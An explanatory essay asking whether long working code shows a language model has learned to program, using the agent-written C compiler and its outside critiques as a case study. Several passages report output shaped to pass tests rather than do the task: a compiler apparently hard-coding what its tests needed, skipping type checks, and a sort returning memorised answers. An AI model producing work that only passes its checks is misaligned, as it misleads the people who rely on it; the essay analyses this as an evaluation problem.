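# Does working code show that a language model has learned to program?

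## What the claim says and what its terms mean

A language model is a neural network that predicts the next piece of a text from the text so far. Models of this kind run chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, and because the public internet holds a great deal of source code, they also write computer programs. In 2021 the best of them managed short single functions, and not reliably. In 2026 they write programs of 100,000 lines that run, among them the C compiler that Carlini describes in *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes*. (A compiler is a program that translates source code into a form a machine can run.)

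One line of reasoning holds that output like this cannot come from luck or copying, so the model must have learned to program. Call it the argument from output. In steps:

1. The output is long.
2. It is coherent: a function near the end uses a data structure from the beginning in the way the beginning requires.
3. It works.
4. Nothing short of having learned the task would explain output that is long, coherent and working.
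5. So the model has learned the task.

Anyone can check the first two steps by opening the files. Steps 3 and 5 are harder to check because people mean quite different things by "works" in step 3 and by "learned the task" in step 5. Most of the disagreement is about step 4.

Length matters to the argument because the chance of getting every line right by luck falls quickly as a program grows. Suppose each line had a 99.9% chance of being right, independently of the rest. A 1,000-line program would be flawless a little more than a third of the time, and a 100,000-line program less than once in 10^43 attempts. This calculation is only an illustration, since real errors are not independent and real programs run with errors in them. But it explains why hardly anyone attributes a large working program to chance, and why copying is the serious alternative to the explanation that the model has learned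 to program.

The programmer antirez had used the same reasoning earlier, on a much smaller scale. In an essay looking back on 2023, antirez described asking OpenAI's GPT-4 for a script to group holiday-flat bookings by month and year and average the prices. The script worked at the first attempt. Antirez reasoned that the model had almost certainly never seen a program that grouped things in exactly that way, so it could not simply be regurgitating text. But antirez concluded only that models could interpolate "to some extent" between programs in their training data, and reported that for systems programming in C they almost never gave an experienced programmer an acceptable solution.

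### How a language model writes a program

A model reads and writes tokens, which are words or parts of words. A common method of splitting text keeps frequent words whole and breaks up rarer ones, so that "highest" becomes "high" and "est", as van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues (2026) explain in *Agentic Large Language Models*. The probability of a whole text is then a product of probabilities for single tokens, each depending on all the tokens before it:

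P(w₁, …, wₖ) = P(w₁) × P(w₂ | w₁) × … × P(wₖ | w₁, …, wₖ₋₁)

In training, the model predicts each token in a text from the tokens before it. The text itself supplies the right answers, so nobody has to label anything. To generate text, the model computes a probability for each possible next token. The software around it picks one, adds it to the text, and runs the model again on the longer text. Repeating these steps produces programs of any length.

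The model produces a likely continuation of its prompt, which may or may not be true or, if it is code, work. Poesia's Stanford lecture *Code Generation* gives an example of each outcome. Given the start of a Python function described as turning the list 1, 3, 2 into 1, 2, 3, GPT-3 wrote a correct sorting function. Given the start of a sentence about a little-known former Stanford student, it wrote a fluent but false biography. Nothing in the biography's wording showed that it was false, whereas a reader can at least test a program by running it.

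Most developers also train their models with rewards. The model produces an attempt, something scores it, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. Code suits this method because a machine can score it. A compiler rejects any program that breaks the rules of the language. A test suite is a set of inputs with their expected results, and it rejects any program that gives a different result for any of those inputs. Both are checkers, which accept or reject output automatically.

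An agent is a model running in a loop in which it can write files, run programs, read the results and try again. Van Duijn and colleagues describe an agent as a language model plus a harness, which is the code that builds the prompts, calls the tools, tracks progress and runs the model again. This changes what step 3 of the argument means, because a program that works after an agent has finished with it may not have worked when the model first wrote it, and somebody usually chose the tests whose results led the agent to keep going.

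### Grades of "it works"

A program parses when its text obeys the grammar of the language, so a C program with a missing semicolon does not parse. It compiles when the compiler also accepts every name and type, so misspelling `best` as `bset` can stop it from compiling. It passes the given tests when it returns the expected result for every input in those tests. It does what its users need when it behaves properly on the inputs they actually give it. A proof of correctness shows mathematically that the program meets a written specification on every possible input.

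Here is a function in C that ought to return the largest number in a list `a` of `n` whole numbers:

```c
int largest(int a[], int n) {
    int best = 0;
    for (int i = 0; i < n; i++) if (a[i] > best) best = a[i];
    return best;
}
```

The function goes through the list and keeps the largest value so far in `best`. It parses and compiles. It returns 9 for the list 3, 9, 4 and 7 for the list 7, 1, so it passes a test suite made of those two lists. For −5, −2 it returns 0, which is not in the list, because `best` starts at 0. This bug wouldn't affect a shop's stock counts, which are never negative, but it would affect a weather station's temperature readings when they are all below zero. If `best` starts at `a[0]`, the first entry, the function is correct for every list that has an entry, but on an empty list it reads memory outside the list.

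Poesia's lecture gives a more blatant example. Suppose the only specification for a sorting function is three examples, with lists of four, three and one numbers. A function can check the length of the list, return the matching answer from the examples, and pass every test without sorting anything. Formal specifications can leave gaps too. If the specification requires only that the output be in order, a function that always returns the list 1, 2 satisfies it, and a proof of its correctness would be valid. The specification must also require that the output contain the same items as the input.

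Even a sensible specification and a careful proof can leave something out. *Extra, Extra* (Bloch, 2006) describes a bug in binary search, the standard way to find an item in a sorted list by repeatedly halving it. Jon Bentley had published a version in a well-known textbook, proved it correct and tested it. It found the middle of the remaining stretch with the line `mid = (low + high) / 2`. On a list of about a billion items or more, `low + high` can exceed the largest whole number the variable can hold, so the sum wraps round to a negative value and the search fails. The proof missed this because its reasoning was sound only for mathematical integers, which have no maximum. Bloch had put the same line into Java's standard library, where it stayed for about nine years before it broke someone's program. Two years later he added that the fix originally offered for C and C++ wasn't guaranteed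 to work either.

So the grades are not strictly ordered. Plenty of software does what its users need although nobody has proved anything about it, and a proved program can fail its users if the specification missed what they wanted. When somebody reports that a model's program "works", it helps to ask which of these they checked. Nearly always, they checked that it compiles and passes tests.

Early models often wrote code that parsed but did not behave correctly. *Large Language Models are not Models of Natural Language* (2021) cites an error analysis in which even the smallest models wrote grammatical Python about 80% of the time, and larger ones over 90%. Most failures were in what the code did. On problems with several constraints, a typical program accounted for only one of them.

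### From resemblance to execution

For some time, researchers mostly judged code by comparing it with a reference answer instead of running it. They used measures such as BLEU, which scores the overlap of words between two texts from 0 to 1. *Do Large Language Models Pay Similar Attention Like Human Programmers* (2023) explains that CodeBLEU, a later variant, also takes the structure of the code into account. The `largest` function shows why similarity to a reference answer is a poor test of whether code works. The faulty and repaired versions differ by a few characters, so they are almost identical as text. A correct version that sorts the list and returns the last item would share very little text with either.

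Some researchers had already begun evaluating generated code by running it for narrower tasks, such as translating between programming languages. In *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, Chen, Tworek and colleagues at OpenAI (2021) argued for doing the same when a model writes a function from an English description. The paper introduced Codex, a version of GPT trained further on 159 gigabytes of Python from the code-hosting site GitHub. Its benchmark, HumanEval, has 164 problems with an average of 7.7 tests each. The researchers wrote the problems by hand because GitHub already held solutions to many published ones, and a model might have been trained on them.

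Their measure, pass@k, is the chance that at least one of k attempts at a problem passes all its tests. To estimate it they generated n programs per problem (200 in their case), counted the number c that passed, and computed

pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

averaged over the problems, where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k things from n. The fraction is the chance that k programs picked at random from the n are all failures.

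Codex solved 28.8% of the problems with one attempt at each, and GPT-3 solved none. With 100 attempts per problem, the same Codex model solved 70.2%, because a problem counted as solved if any attempt passed the tests. Chen and colleagues also computed BLEU scores for Codex's programs and found that the scores of correct and incorrect programs overlapped heavily, so a higher BLEU score does not necessarily mean more working code.

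Scoring code by running it was a clear improvement, and is a large part of why the argument from output is stronger for code than for essays. But Chen and colleagues' term for what they measured, "functional correctness", is a little too strong, because a pass on HumanEval means only that a program gave the right results on seven or eight inputs.

### What "has learned the task" can mean

The least demanding meaning is reliable success, which means that the model usually produces a program that does what was asked, for requests from a stated range and under stated conditions. This meaning leaves open how the model does it. The claim is about a range of requests, and a single program, however long, answers only one of them. *Competence-Based Evaluation of Logical Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026) recommends a procedure for reasoning tests that also suits programming: say what the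 competence is, define a family of tasks of controlled complexity, present each task in several equivalent forms, and report where the answers stay correct.

On a stronger reading, a model has learned to program if it internally represents what programs do when they run, and not only what their text tends to look like. In Patel's March 2023 interview *Ilya Sutskever*, the OpenAI co-founder gave a well-known defence of this idea, arguing that predicting the next token well requires understanding the reality that produced it. This is a testable conjecture about what training leads to. In *Emergent Representations of Program Semantics in Language Models Trained on Programs*, Jin and Rinard (2023) trained a small model to predict the next token of programs that steer a figure around a grid. From the model's internal activity, a simple classifier could identify intermediate positions that the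 training text never showed.

The most demanding meaning is that the model understands programs as a good programmer does. In *Programming as Theory Building*, Naur (1985) held that programmers who understand a program can explain how its parts correspond to the real-world matters it deals with, justify why each part is as it is, and respond sensibly when someone wants it changed. He called this having the theory of the program, and thought that no text could fully convey it.

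In one of Naur's cases, a group of programmers set out to extend a compiler that another group had written. They had the full source code and extensive design notes, but several times they proposed additions that would have destroyed the structure that gave the design its power. The original group saw the problem at once and offered simple alternatives. Later programmers worked on the extended compiler without that advice, and after about ten years the old structure was still visible but no longer effective. Naur argued that a change can produce the right behaviour and still show that its author missed the idea of the program. If he is right, working output is weak evidence of this kind of understanding, whether the author is a person or a model, and how the author handles the next change would be better evidence.

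Two people can therefore agree on every fact about a model's program and still disagree about step 5 if one means reliable success and the other means what Naur meant.

### "Must have" and "probably has"

Step 4 allows no other explanation, which makes the argument both impressive and easy to refute. How strongly the output supports the conclusion depends on how much more likely that output is if the model has learned the task than if it has not. Someone who starts at even odds and judges the output a hundred times more likely if the model has learned the task should end up about 99% confident. To conclude that the model "must" have learned it, the output would have to be impossible otherwise. A single realistic way of producing the output without learning the task would therefore refute the argument, but it would only weaken a claim that the model has probably learned the task.

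Critics often object to the strong wording of the claim. In *Rumors of AGI’s arrival have been greatly exaggerated*, Marcus writes that benchmark success "per se does not entail general intelligence". That seems correct, but evidence can make a conclusion very likely without entailing it. *Against LLM Reductionism* cautions against assuming either that something must happen inside a language model or that it cannot.

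Step 4 is meant to close the gap between what cognitive scientists call performance and competence. Performance is how well a system does on a particular occasion. Competence is the underlying capacity that would let it meet the standard under ideal conditions. *Anthropocentric Bias in Language Model Evaluation* (Millière and Rathkopf, 2024) illustrates the difference with one student who passes an exam by cheating, without knowing the subject, and another who knows the subject but fails from nerves.

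Every objection to the argument from output rests on the worry that the model may be like a student who cheats. *Deflating Deflationism* (Grzankowski, Keeling and colleagues, 2025) describes a student who does well on one tutor's arithmetic tests but no better than chance on everybody else's. The tutor begins to suspect that the student cheated, or had memorised the answers to old questions. A new set of questions exposes the student, which another look at the good results would not have done.

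The case of the nervous student matters just as much, and Millière and Rathkopf complain that researchers studying language models tend to forget it. A model may fail a test for reasons that have little to do with the ability being tested. Many models have miscounted the letter r in "strawberry". Grzankowski and colleagues attribute this to the way text is split into tokens, since the model may receive the word as "str", "aw" and "berry" and have no direct access to its letters. They say this is more like a fault of eyesight than of reasoning. They argue that a failed test should lower confidence that a model has an ability only if the failure has no equally good explanation that is compatible with the model having it.

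## A test case: the C compiler written by Claude agents in 2026

The C compiler that Carlini described in February 2026 is a good test case for the argument from output because it is long, anyone can download and run it, and professional compiler developers have read its code. Carlini, a researcher at Anthropic, had 16 agents write it from scratch, all running the company's Claude Opus 4.6 model. In two weeks they produced 100,000 lines of Rust. The compiler can compile the Linux kernel, which is one of the most demanding C programs.

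### What a C compiler has to do

Take this short piece of C:

```c
#define HOUR 3600
int day(int extra) { return 24 * HOUR + extra; }
```

First, a preprocessor pastes in any other files the program includes, such as the headers that declare the standard library's functions. In this example, it also replaces `HOUR` with `3600`. A lexer then splits the text into its smallest meaningful pieces, such as `return`, `24` and `*`. Compiler writers call these pieces tokens, but they are different from a language model's tokens. A parser then arranges the pieces into a tree that records how they fit together. The multiplication is one branch of the addition in this tree, so it happens first.

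The compiler must also work out what each name refers to and what type each value has. In `day`, `extra` is a whole number, so adding it is allowed. If it were a struct, a bundle of several values under one name, the C standard would forbid the addition and require the compiler to report the mistake.

Most compilers next translate the tree into an intermediate representation, a simpler language that isn't tied to any processor. In a common form, static single assignment (SSA), each variable receives a value at only one place in the code, which makes it easy to trace where values come from. Optimisation passes rewrite this representation to make the program faster or smaller. One of them, constant folding, would calculate 24 × 3600 during compilation and replace it with 86400.

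A code generator then produces assembly language, the readable form of one kind of processor's instructions. It has to choose which values to keep in registers, the processor's few very fast storage slots, and which to leave in slower memory. On an ordinary desktop processor, a good compiler can reduce `day` to two instructions:

```
leal 86400(%rdi), %eax
ret
```

The first adds 86400 to `extra` and puts the sum where the caller will look for it, and the second returns to the caller.

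Finally, an assembler encodes the instructions as bytes, and a linker joins code from separate files into one program, filling in the addresses of functions that one file uses and another defines. *CCC vs GCC* (2026) explains that these two stages are harder than they look. Desktop processors have thousands of instruction variants, and one wrong bit can turn an instruction into a different one. But the assembler and linker are often separate programs, so a new compiler can use existing ones.

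### Carlini's experiment

Carlini asked for an optimising compiler that depended on no other software and could replace the established compiler GCC, compile Linux, and produce code for several kinds of processor. He named a few design features, such as an SSA representation, but did not say how to build them.

Each agent ran in a loop in its own isolated environment. When one session ended, another began with a fresh copy of the code and no memory of earlier sessions except the notes left in the files. No agent was in charge of the others. An agent claimed a job, such as parsing `if` statements, by adding a small file to the shared repository. It usually picked whatever looked like the obvious next problem. Carlini gave a few agents ongoing jobs, including merging duplicated code and making the compiler's output more efficient.

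Over nearly 2,000 sessions, the agents read 2 billion tokens and wrote 140 million, at a cost of just under $20,000. The finished compiler has about 100,000 lines, so they wrote about 1,400 tokens per line, while a line of code takes perhaps a dozen. They must have used most of the tokens they wrote on reasoning, commands and code they later replaced, so they did not write the compiler in one correct pass from top to bottom.

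The agents had no internet access and used only Rust's standard library. Carlini wrote tests and supplied GCC as a reference, but according to *CCC*, Anthropic's README in the project's public repository, no human worked on the code with the agents or commented on its quality.

Carlini had given earlier Claude models the same project. The first Opus 4 models could barely produce a working compiler. Opus 4.5 produced one that passed large test suites but couldn't compile any large real-world program.

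### What worked and what did not

The new compiler built a version of Linux 6.9 that starts up on x86, ARM and RISC-V processors. It also compiled the databases SQLite and PostgreSQL, the video software FFmpeg and the game Doom. It passed 99% of the tests in most of the compiler test suites that Carlini tried, including GCC's "torture" suite.

On x86, Linux starts in an old 16-bit mode, and the code for that phase has to fit into 32 kilobytes. The agents' compiler produced more than 60 kilobytes, so it used GCC to compile that code instead. The agents had begun an assembler and a linker late in the project, and both still had bugs, so Carlini's demonstration used GCC's. Programs built with the agents' compiler ran more slowly than programs built with GCC with all optimisations switched off. Carlini tried hard to remove several of these limitations but only partly succeeded, because new features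 and bug fixes frequently broke things that had worked before. Naur judged programmers by how they handle the next change, and by that standard these breakages are the most damaging of the problems described here, although they are common in human teams too.

According to the README, a later version uses its own assembler and linker by default, passes all 237 of PostgreSQL's regression tests, and has built more than 150 further projects. Claude wrote the README except for one paragraph, in which a human warns that nobody has validated the code for correctness and that the documentation may contain false claims.

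Outsiders soon ran their own tests. In *CCC vs GCC*, the compiler compiled all 2,844 C files of a Linux 6.9 build without an error, but linking failed with about 40,000 errors because the compiler had written faulty instructions for the linker about which addresses to fill in. This doesn't contradict Carlini's result, since his demonstration relied on GCC's assembler and linker, while the failed build apparently used the new compiler's own assembler.

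In the same comparison, SQLite compiled by the agents' compiler returned correct results for every query, but it took 2 hours and 6 minutes to finish a benchmark that an unoptimised GCC version finished in about 10 seconds. Nearly all of that time went on one query, which took about 158,000 times as long as in the GCC version. *CCC vs GCC* attributes this to poor use of registers, which made each step perhaps ten times slower, and says that the delay compounded over a billion steps. That can't be right, because a billion steps that are each ten times slower take only ten times as long in total. The GCC version also couldn't have run a billion steps in the twentieth of a second it needed. More likely, the two copies of SQLite carried out the query in different ways, which would mean that the compiler had changed the program's behaviour while leaving its answers correct.

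*Embracing AI with Claude's C Compiler*, a satirical Chips and Cheese article with real measurements, gives a better idea of the typical slowdown. Across eight C programs from a standard benchmark suite, performance was on average more than 70% lower than with GCC. One of the eight programs crashed every time on an ARM processor.

### Jones's inspection

Derek Jones has written commercial compilers and a book that goes through the C standard sentence by sentence. After a few hours with the source code, Jones wrote in *Investigating an LLM generated C compiler* (Shape of Code) that it was surprisingly well organised. Jones first thought the agents had regurgitated pieces of existing compilers, but searches for a selection of the comments found no matches. This is some evidence against word-for-word copying, but it doesn't rule out reworked code. Hebisch (2026) replied in *Re: Analysis on Anthropic's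 LLM generated C compiler* that anyone can change variable names and control structures mechanically.

Jones then tested the compiler on examples of rare C features from the book. It handled complex numbers, special characters in names, awkward rules about where a name is valid, and oddities of the preprocessor. These results are stronger evidence than compiling another ordinary program would be, because a lot of software never uses these features.

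It did much worse on programs that break the rules. It accepted arithmetic on structs, and it accepted two declarations of the same name in the same place. *Evaluating Claude’s C Compiler Against GCC* gave six faulty programs to both compilers, with these results:

| Fault in the program | Agents' compiler | GCC |
|---|---|---|
| Missing semicolon | error | error |
| Undeclared variable | error | error |
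| Text assigned to a whole number, `int x = "hello"` | accepted silently | warning |
| Too many arguments in a function call | accepted silently | error |
| Function without a return type | accepted silently | warning |
| Same variable defined twice with different values | accepted silently | error |

The compiler keeps track of types, though its missing errors fit Jones's suggestion that it does no type checking at all. The same comparison tested `_Generic`, a C feature that selects an expression according to the type of a value, and the compiler selected the correct expression for four different types. It therefore had the information it needed to report an error for `int x = "hello"`, but no check that used it.

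Jones also found that one optimisation in the compiler's source code had no effect on the few programs tested. When a program needs the result of an expression such as `a * b` twice and neither value has changed in between, common subexpression elimination should make it calculate the result once and reuse it. In Jones's tests, the machine code still did the calculation twice. In the mailing-list post *An LLM generated C compiler*, Jones (2026) remarked that noticing such a failure takes very different skills from writing the optimisation.

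### Why the tests missed these faults

Each integration test in the repository contains a C program, the output it should print and the exit code it should return. The test fails if the compiler rejects the program or if the output or exit code is wrong. A compiler that never checks types can therefore pass every test, as long as it translates valid programs correctly. Adding type checks could even make it fail some tests, because a check that is slightly too strict will reject a valid program. Compiling Linux and SQLite doesn't test whether the compiler rejects invalid programs either, since their code is already valid.

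The useless optimisation passed the tests for a similar reason. A program prints the same result whether it computes `a * b` once or twice, so a test that checks only the result will pass either way. Somebody would have to inspect the machine code, or measure its speed, to see the difference.

Another explanation for the missing checks, from Jones, is that most of the C code in the training data compiles, so it contains few of the mistakes a compiler must catch. This may have contributed, but unlike the tests, it can't explain the useless optimisation. The tests don't explain everything either, because the compiler's output was slow even though Carlini had made one agent responsible for its efficiency.

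A free collection of tests covers the 80 sections of the C standard that set out such constraints, and Jones proposes adding it to the project's test suite. This would show whether the agents could write the missing checks once the tests required them.

### Lattner's review

Chris Lattner created LLVM, a widely used set of compiler components, and its C compiler, Clang. In *The Claude C Compiler*, Lattner (2026) reviewed the project's history and found that the first major batch of code laid down the basic architecture, and that the design stayed coherent across the program's parts as it grew. The design was conventional, and its intermediate representation has counterparts to LLVM features such as `GetElementPtr`, an instruction for calculating addresses. Lattner saw nothing novel in the compiler and compared it to a "competent textbook implementation" of the kind a strong undergraduate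 team might build early in a project.

Lattner also wrote that Claude had "effectively translated large swaths" of LLVM and GCC into Rust. His review includes no side-by-side comparison to support this. He didn't consider such translation a fault, having learned from GCC himself while building Clang.

The faults Lattner listed suggest a program shaped more to pass tests than to solve the general problem. One optimiser re-reads the assembly text that the code generator has written. By then the compiler has discarded much of the information about the program that an intermediate representation would have kept. The parser recovers poorly from errors. The compiler also appeared not to read the system's header files, and to have what its tests needed hard-coded instead. Lattner considered this last fault the most serious, and a sign that the compiler wouldn't work well beyond its test suite.

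The claim about headers looks doubtful. Within hours of the release, a user reported that the README's "hello world" example failed on fresh installations of two common Linux systems. According to the error message, which *CCC vs GCC* reproduces, the compiler couldn't find a header included on line 34 of the system's `stdio.h`, so it was reading at least one system header. But Lattner's broader criticism would lead one to expect this kind of failure, where a program works on the machines its authors tested it on and fails on others.

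Regehr (2026) tested that criticism more directly. John Regehr's research group makes Csmith and YARPGen, which generate random valid C programs to expose compiler bugs. In an earlier trial, the agents' compiler had mistranslated 14 of 101 Csmith programs and 5 of 101 YARPGen programs. It reported no errors, but the compiled programs gave wrong results. Regehr used YARPGen to find more such cases, cut each down to a few lines and passed it to OpenAI's coding agent Codex, a much later system than the 2021 model of that name.

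After Codex had fixed 11 bugs, the compiler mistranslated none of about 200,000 new YARPGen programs and none of about 200,000 programs from Csmith, which Regehr had not used to find the bugs. Many of the bugs concerned the difference between signed and unsigned numbers. In C, for example, −8 converted to an unsigned 32-bit number becomes 4,294,967,288, but the compiler could still treat it as −8. Regehr thought these were the mistakes of someone who had written a C compiler without reading the standard carefully. Still, a small set of repairs helped, although the compiler could easily have been too specialised to its tests for that. Both tools generate only valid programs, and only from part of the language, so this result does not address the missing checks.

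### Later compilers

Agents have since got past some of these limits. *TinyMonOS* (Monperrus, 2026) describes a single agent, running Claude Sonnet 5, that wrote a small operating system and the C compiler, assembler and linker that build it. The compiler handles only a reduced form of C, and GCC had to build the first copy of the tools. That copy then compiled the tools' source code into a second copy, which compiled the same source code into an identical third. In *Persistent Recursive Worlds Enable Autonomous Software Evolution* (2026), agents running another company's model, DeepSeek V4 Flash, wrote a C compiler that passed 61 of 100 Csmith programs at first and 93 later. The other seven also timed out under Clang. In *CompCert4Lean* (2026), agents spent six weeks moving an existing C compiler, and the proof that it preserves the meaning of programs, into the proof language Lean.

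Success on large projects was still far from routine in mid-2026. *SWE-Marathon* (Desai, Hu and colleagues, 2026) set 20 long programming tasks, including building a C compiler in Rust that matched GCC in 896 comparisons. None of the 13 systems tested succeeded in more than 30% of its attempts across the 20 tasks.

### Two readings of the same compiler

People who disagree about what Carlini's agents showed mostly agree on the facts, such as that the compiler lets some faulty programs through. A sceptic can say that anyone who understood a compiler's purpose would have checked types even if no test required it, so the agents had learned to satisfy tests. A defender can answer that Carlini asked for a compiler that builds Linux, and that human contractors also leave out work nobody has asked for or will check.

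The sceptic likewise takes the resemblance to LLVM as a sign that the model reassembled other people's compilers. The defender replies that any well-taught compiler engineer would be expected to produce such a resemblance, and that Lattner himself drew on GCC.

The 11 bugs Regehr found can mean that the compiler needed only 11 small repairs to handle hundreds of thousands of unfamiliar programs, or that it still got basic C arithmetic wrong after two weeks and $20,000. Regehr gives weight to both interpretations. He thinks many programmers couldn't write such a capable compiler in six months, but that people who work on production compilers wouldn't find it useful even as a prototype.

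The agents' fixes kept breaking other features. Sceptics conclude from this that the agents never had what Naur called the theory of their program. Defenders point out that the previous model, given the same project, never produced a compiler that could compile a large program.

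## The case that long working output requires real skill

Anyone who takes the C compiler as evidence of skill has to defend step 4 of the argument from output, which claims that only having learned the task would explain the result. The best defence has four parts. A calculation about reliability rules out luck. Distant parts of a program constrain one another, which rules out imitation that only looks right locally. An argument about prediction explains how training on text could produce programming skill, and an argument about combinations suggests that copying is not enough to explain the result.

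### Reliability over a million tokens

Suppose each token a model writes has a chance e of being a fatal error, one that ruins the whole program, and that these errors are independent. A program of N tokens then survives with probability

(1 − e)^N ≈ exp(−eN)

The approximation is close when e is small. At about a dozen tokens per line, a program of 100,000 lines has roughly a million tokens. For the program to have at least an even chance of working, eN must be no more than ln 2, or about 0.69, so e must be below about 7 in 10 million.

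A working program of this size is therefore good evidence that fatal errors are very rare, or that something finds and repairs them. Carlini's agents had tests that showed what had failed, so the calculation applies to the agents and their tests together, not to the model's first drafts. The result also depends on which errors count as fatal. The compiler passed if only errors that stop it from building Linux count, but it failed if any mistranslation counts, because the 11 bugs Regehr found are about 16 times as many as the formula allows for an even chance of working.

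Yann LeCun, for years the chief AI scientist at Meta, has used the same formula to argue that language models must drift into error. In posts reproduced on the Japanese notes page *自己回帰モデルのLLMは必ず誤る*, he defines e as the chance that a token leaves the tree of correct answers. He concludes that training can reduce e but cannot eliminate the problem, and that solving it would require models that do not generate text one token after another. PPC Land reports that his slides for a seminar at New York University include the condition "assuming independence of errors".

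LeCun holds the error rate e fixed and lets the output length N grow, so the chance of success falls toward zero. A defender of the argument from output starts from a success at large N and infers that e must be tiny. The formula is consistent with both arguments because it doesn't give the value of e. It depends only on the product eN, so a model whose error rate falls tenfold can write ten times as much with the same chance of success.

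The weaker part of LeCun's argument is the assumption that errors are permanent. In the faulty `largest` function, `int best = 0;` is a mistake, but a model can still fix the function by writing `if (n > 0) best = a[0];` on the next line. By LeCun's definition, the first line is therefore still in the tree of correct answers. Sawtell-Rickson (2025), in *Autoregressive Errors are Independent?*, recalls that LeCun conceded in a 2024 interview with Lex Fridman that independence was a strong assumption, and that Fridman asked whether a model might correct itself. Miranda (2026), in *Autoregressive Models + LLMs Exponential Error-Compounding Argument*, accepts the algebra and asks whether errors are still independent and unrecoverable when a checker guides the model.

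LeCun still makes this objection, but it has been a poor forecast of how long a working output could get. The Decoder reports a debate in which he pressed it against Adam Brown, who replied that models solve Mathematical Olympiad problems that were not in their training data.

### Reliability over hours of human work

Tokens are a crude measure of difficulty, because a model can fill thousands of lines with routine code. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, instead measures a task by how long it takes a skilled person. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa et al., 2025) fits a curve of success against task length and defines a model's 50% time horizon as the length at which the curve predicts success half the time. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best model tested, had a 50% horizon of 59 minutes but an 80% horizon of only 15 minutes.

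Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, proposed a simple explanation: the agent has the same chance of failing in each minute of work, counted in the time a human would need. Its chance of completing a task of length t is then

S(t) = 2^(−t/T)

where T is the 50% horizon, which behaves like the half-life of a radioactive substance. This is LeCun's formula with minutes in place of tokens. Doubling the length of a task squares the chance of success, so an agent with even odds of completing Monday's work has a 25% chance of completing Monday's and Tuesday's. The model predicts an 80% horizon 0.32 times as long as the 50% horizon, reasonably close to the 0.25 measured for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Ord took the fit as indirect evidence that long tasks are chains of steps, any of which can end the attempt, and that agents were not very good at recovering from mistakes.

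In *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* (February 2026), Ord withdrew the hypothesis that the risk of failure stays constant during a task. Gus Hamilton had fitted a more flexible curve, exp(−(t/s)^k), where s sets the time scale and a k below 1 means that the risk falls as the task goes on. The fitted k was about 0.6 for most models and 0.37 for humans. On tasks four times as long as the 50% horizon, a constant risk would give a 6% success rate, while these values give about 20% for the models and 31% for humans.

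These curves cannot establish that the risk of failure falls as an agent works on a task. A falling risk would support the argument from output, since it might mean that agents come to understand a program better as they work on it. But *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (Zhao, 2026) proves that a mixture of easy and hard tasks can produce the same curve even if the risk within every task is constant. Suppose half the tasks have a half-life of 10 hours and the other half have a half-life of 10 minutes. The average success rate is 47% on one-hour tasks and 44% on two-hour tasks. It barely falls because the agent already fails nearly all the hard tasks at one hour.

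METR's data suggest that a model can do some tasks and not others. According to *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third of the tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. If failures were random slips that occurred at a steady rate per token, repeated attempts at the same task would have mixed results much more often. The pattern supports the claim that the model has learned particular tasks, but it makes success on one task weaker evidence that it can do another.

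Zhao also tested whether a step is equally hard in a short task and a long one. In all four experiments, which used two openly available models, doubling the number of steps requested lowered accuracy on the same opening steps. The largest part of the drop came from the longer lists the models had to consult. If the same holds for programming, long output is harder to get right than the formula implies.

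In November 2026, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that public models had 50% horizons of up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers. The horizon was doubling about every 3.6 months. On Ord's original model, an increase from 59 minutes to 27 hours would mean that the risk of failure per minute of human work had fallen from about 1.2% to 0.04%, though the two horizons come from different sets of tasks. So LeCun was right that training only reduces the error rate, but the rate has continued to fall.

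The trend in time horizons is more certain than any particular horizon. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reanalysed METR's data and found that the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, while a systematic error in the human times could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3. Horizons at very high reliability are even harder to estimate. Ord notes that two curves that fit the data about equally well give 99% horizons that differ by a factor of 20.

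### Constraints that reach across files

METR doesn't count a thousand separate one-hour maths problems as a thousand-hour task, because a thousand people could do one each. A large program is harder to divide, because a name, type or interface chosen in one file constrains what the other files can contain.

Suppose a program for a weather service has this declaration in one of its first files:

```c
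struct reading {
    int station;
    int tenths;   /* tenths of a degree; -9999 if the sensor failed */
};
```

Thirty files and several thousand lines later, the model has to write a function that returns the average temperature in degrees:

```c
double mean_temp(struct reading r[], int n) {
    double sum = 0;
    int good = 0;
    for (int i = 0; i < n; i++)
        if (r[i].tenths != -9999) { sum += r[i].tenths; good++; }
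    return sum / good / 10;
}
```

A model that wrote whatever is most common in such functions might well write `r[i].temperature`, which the compiler would reject because the struct has no such field. But the code would still compile if the model left out the division by 10 or the check for −9999, the value that marks a broken sensor. For the readings 215, 198 and −9999, the correct average is 20.65 degrees. Without the division, the function returns 206.5, and without the check it returns about −320, which is colder than absolute zero. If every sensor has failed, the function divides zero by zero, so any code that calls it has to handle that case.

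The lines around `mean_temp` don't give the unit or the marker. To get them right, the model has to use text far from those lines, which is either still in its input or has to be read again from the first file. The model needs skill, rather than exceptional memory, to recognise that an earlier decision applies here and work out what it requires.

Some constraints are better evidence than others. Many real data sets use −9999 for missing values, so a model could write that check without using the declaration. An unusual marker such as −7313 would be a better test. Changing the marker in the first file and seeing whether the model's later code changes with it would be better still.

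Carlini's compiler has many constraints of this kind, since its parser, intermediate representation and code generators all have to agree about the same data. Lattner's finding that the design stayed coherent as it grew suggests that the agents mostly respected these constraints. Many of the bugs Regehr found look like cases where they did not. A C programmer declares a number as signed or unsigned once, and every later stage of the compiler has to treat it accordingly. The agents' compiler sometimes failed to do this, and the Rust compiler could not detect the mistake.

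### What predicting text requires

Sutskever claimed in 2023 that predicting text well means understanding what produced it, which would explain how a model trained on text could come to respect such constraints. He illustrated the claim with a detective novel in a conversation that March with Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang. On the last page, the detective gathers everyone together and announces the murderer's name, which the model has to predict. A reader who has followed the clues can fill in the name, but knowing how detective novels usually sound is little help.

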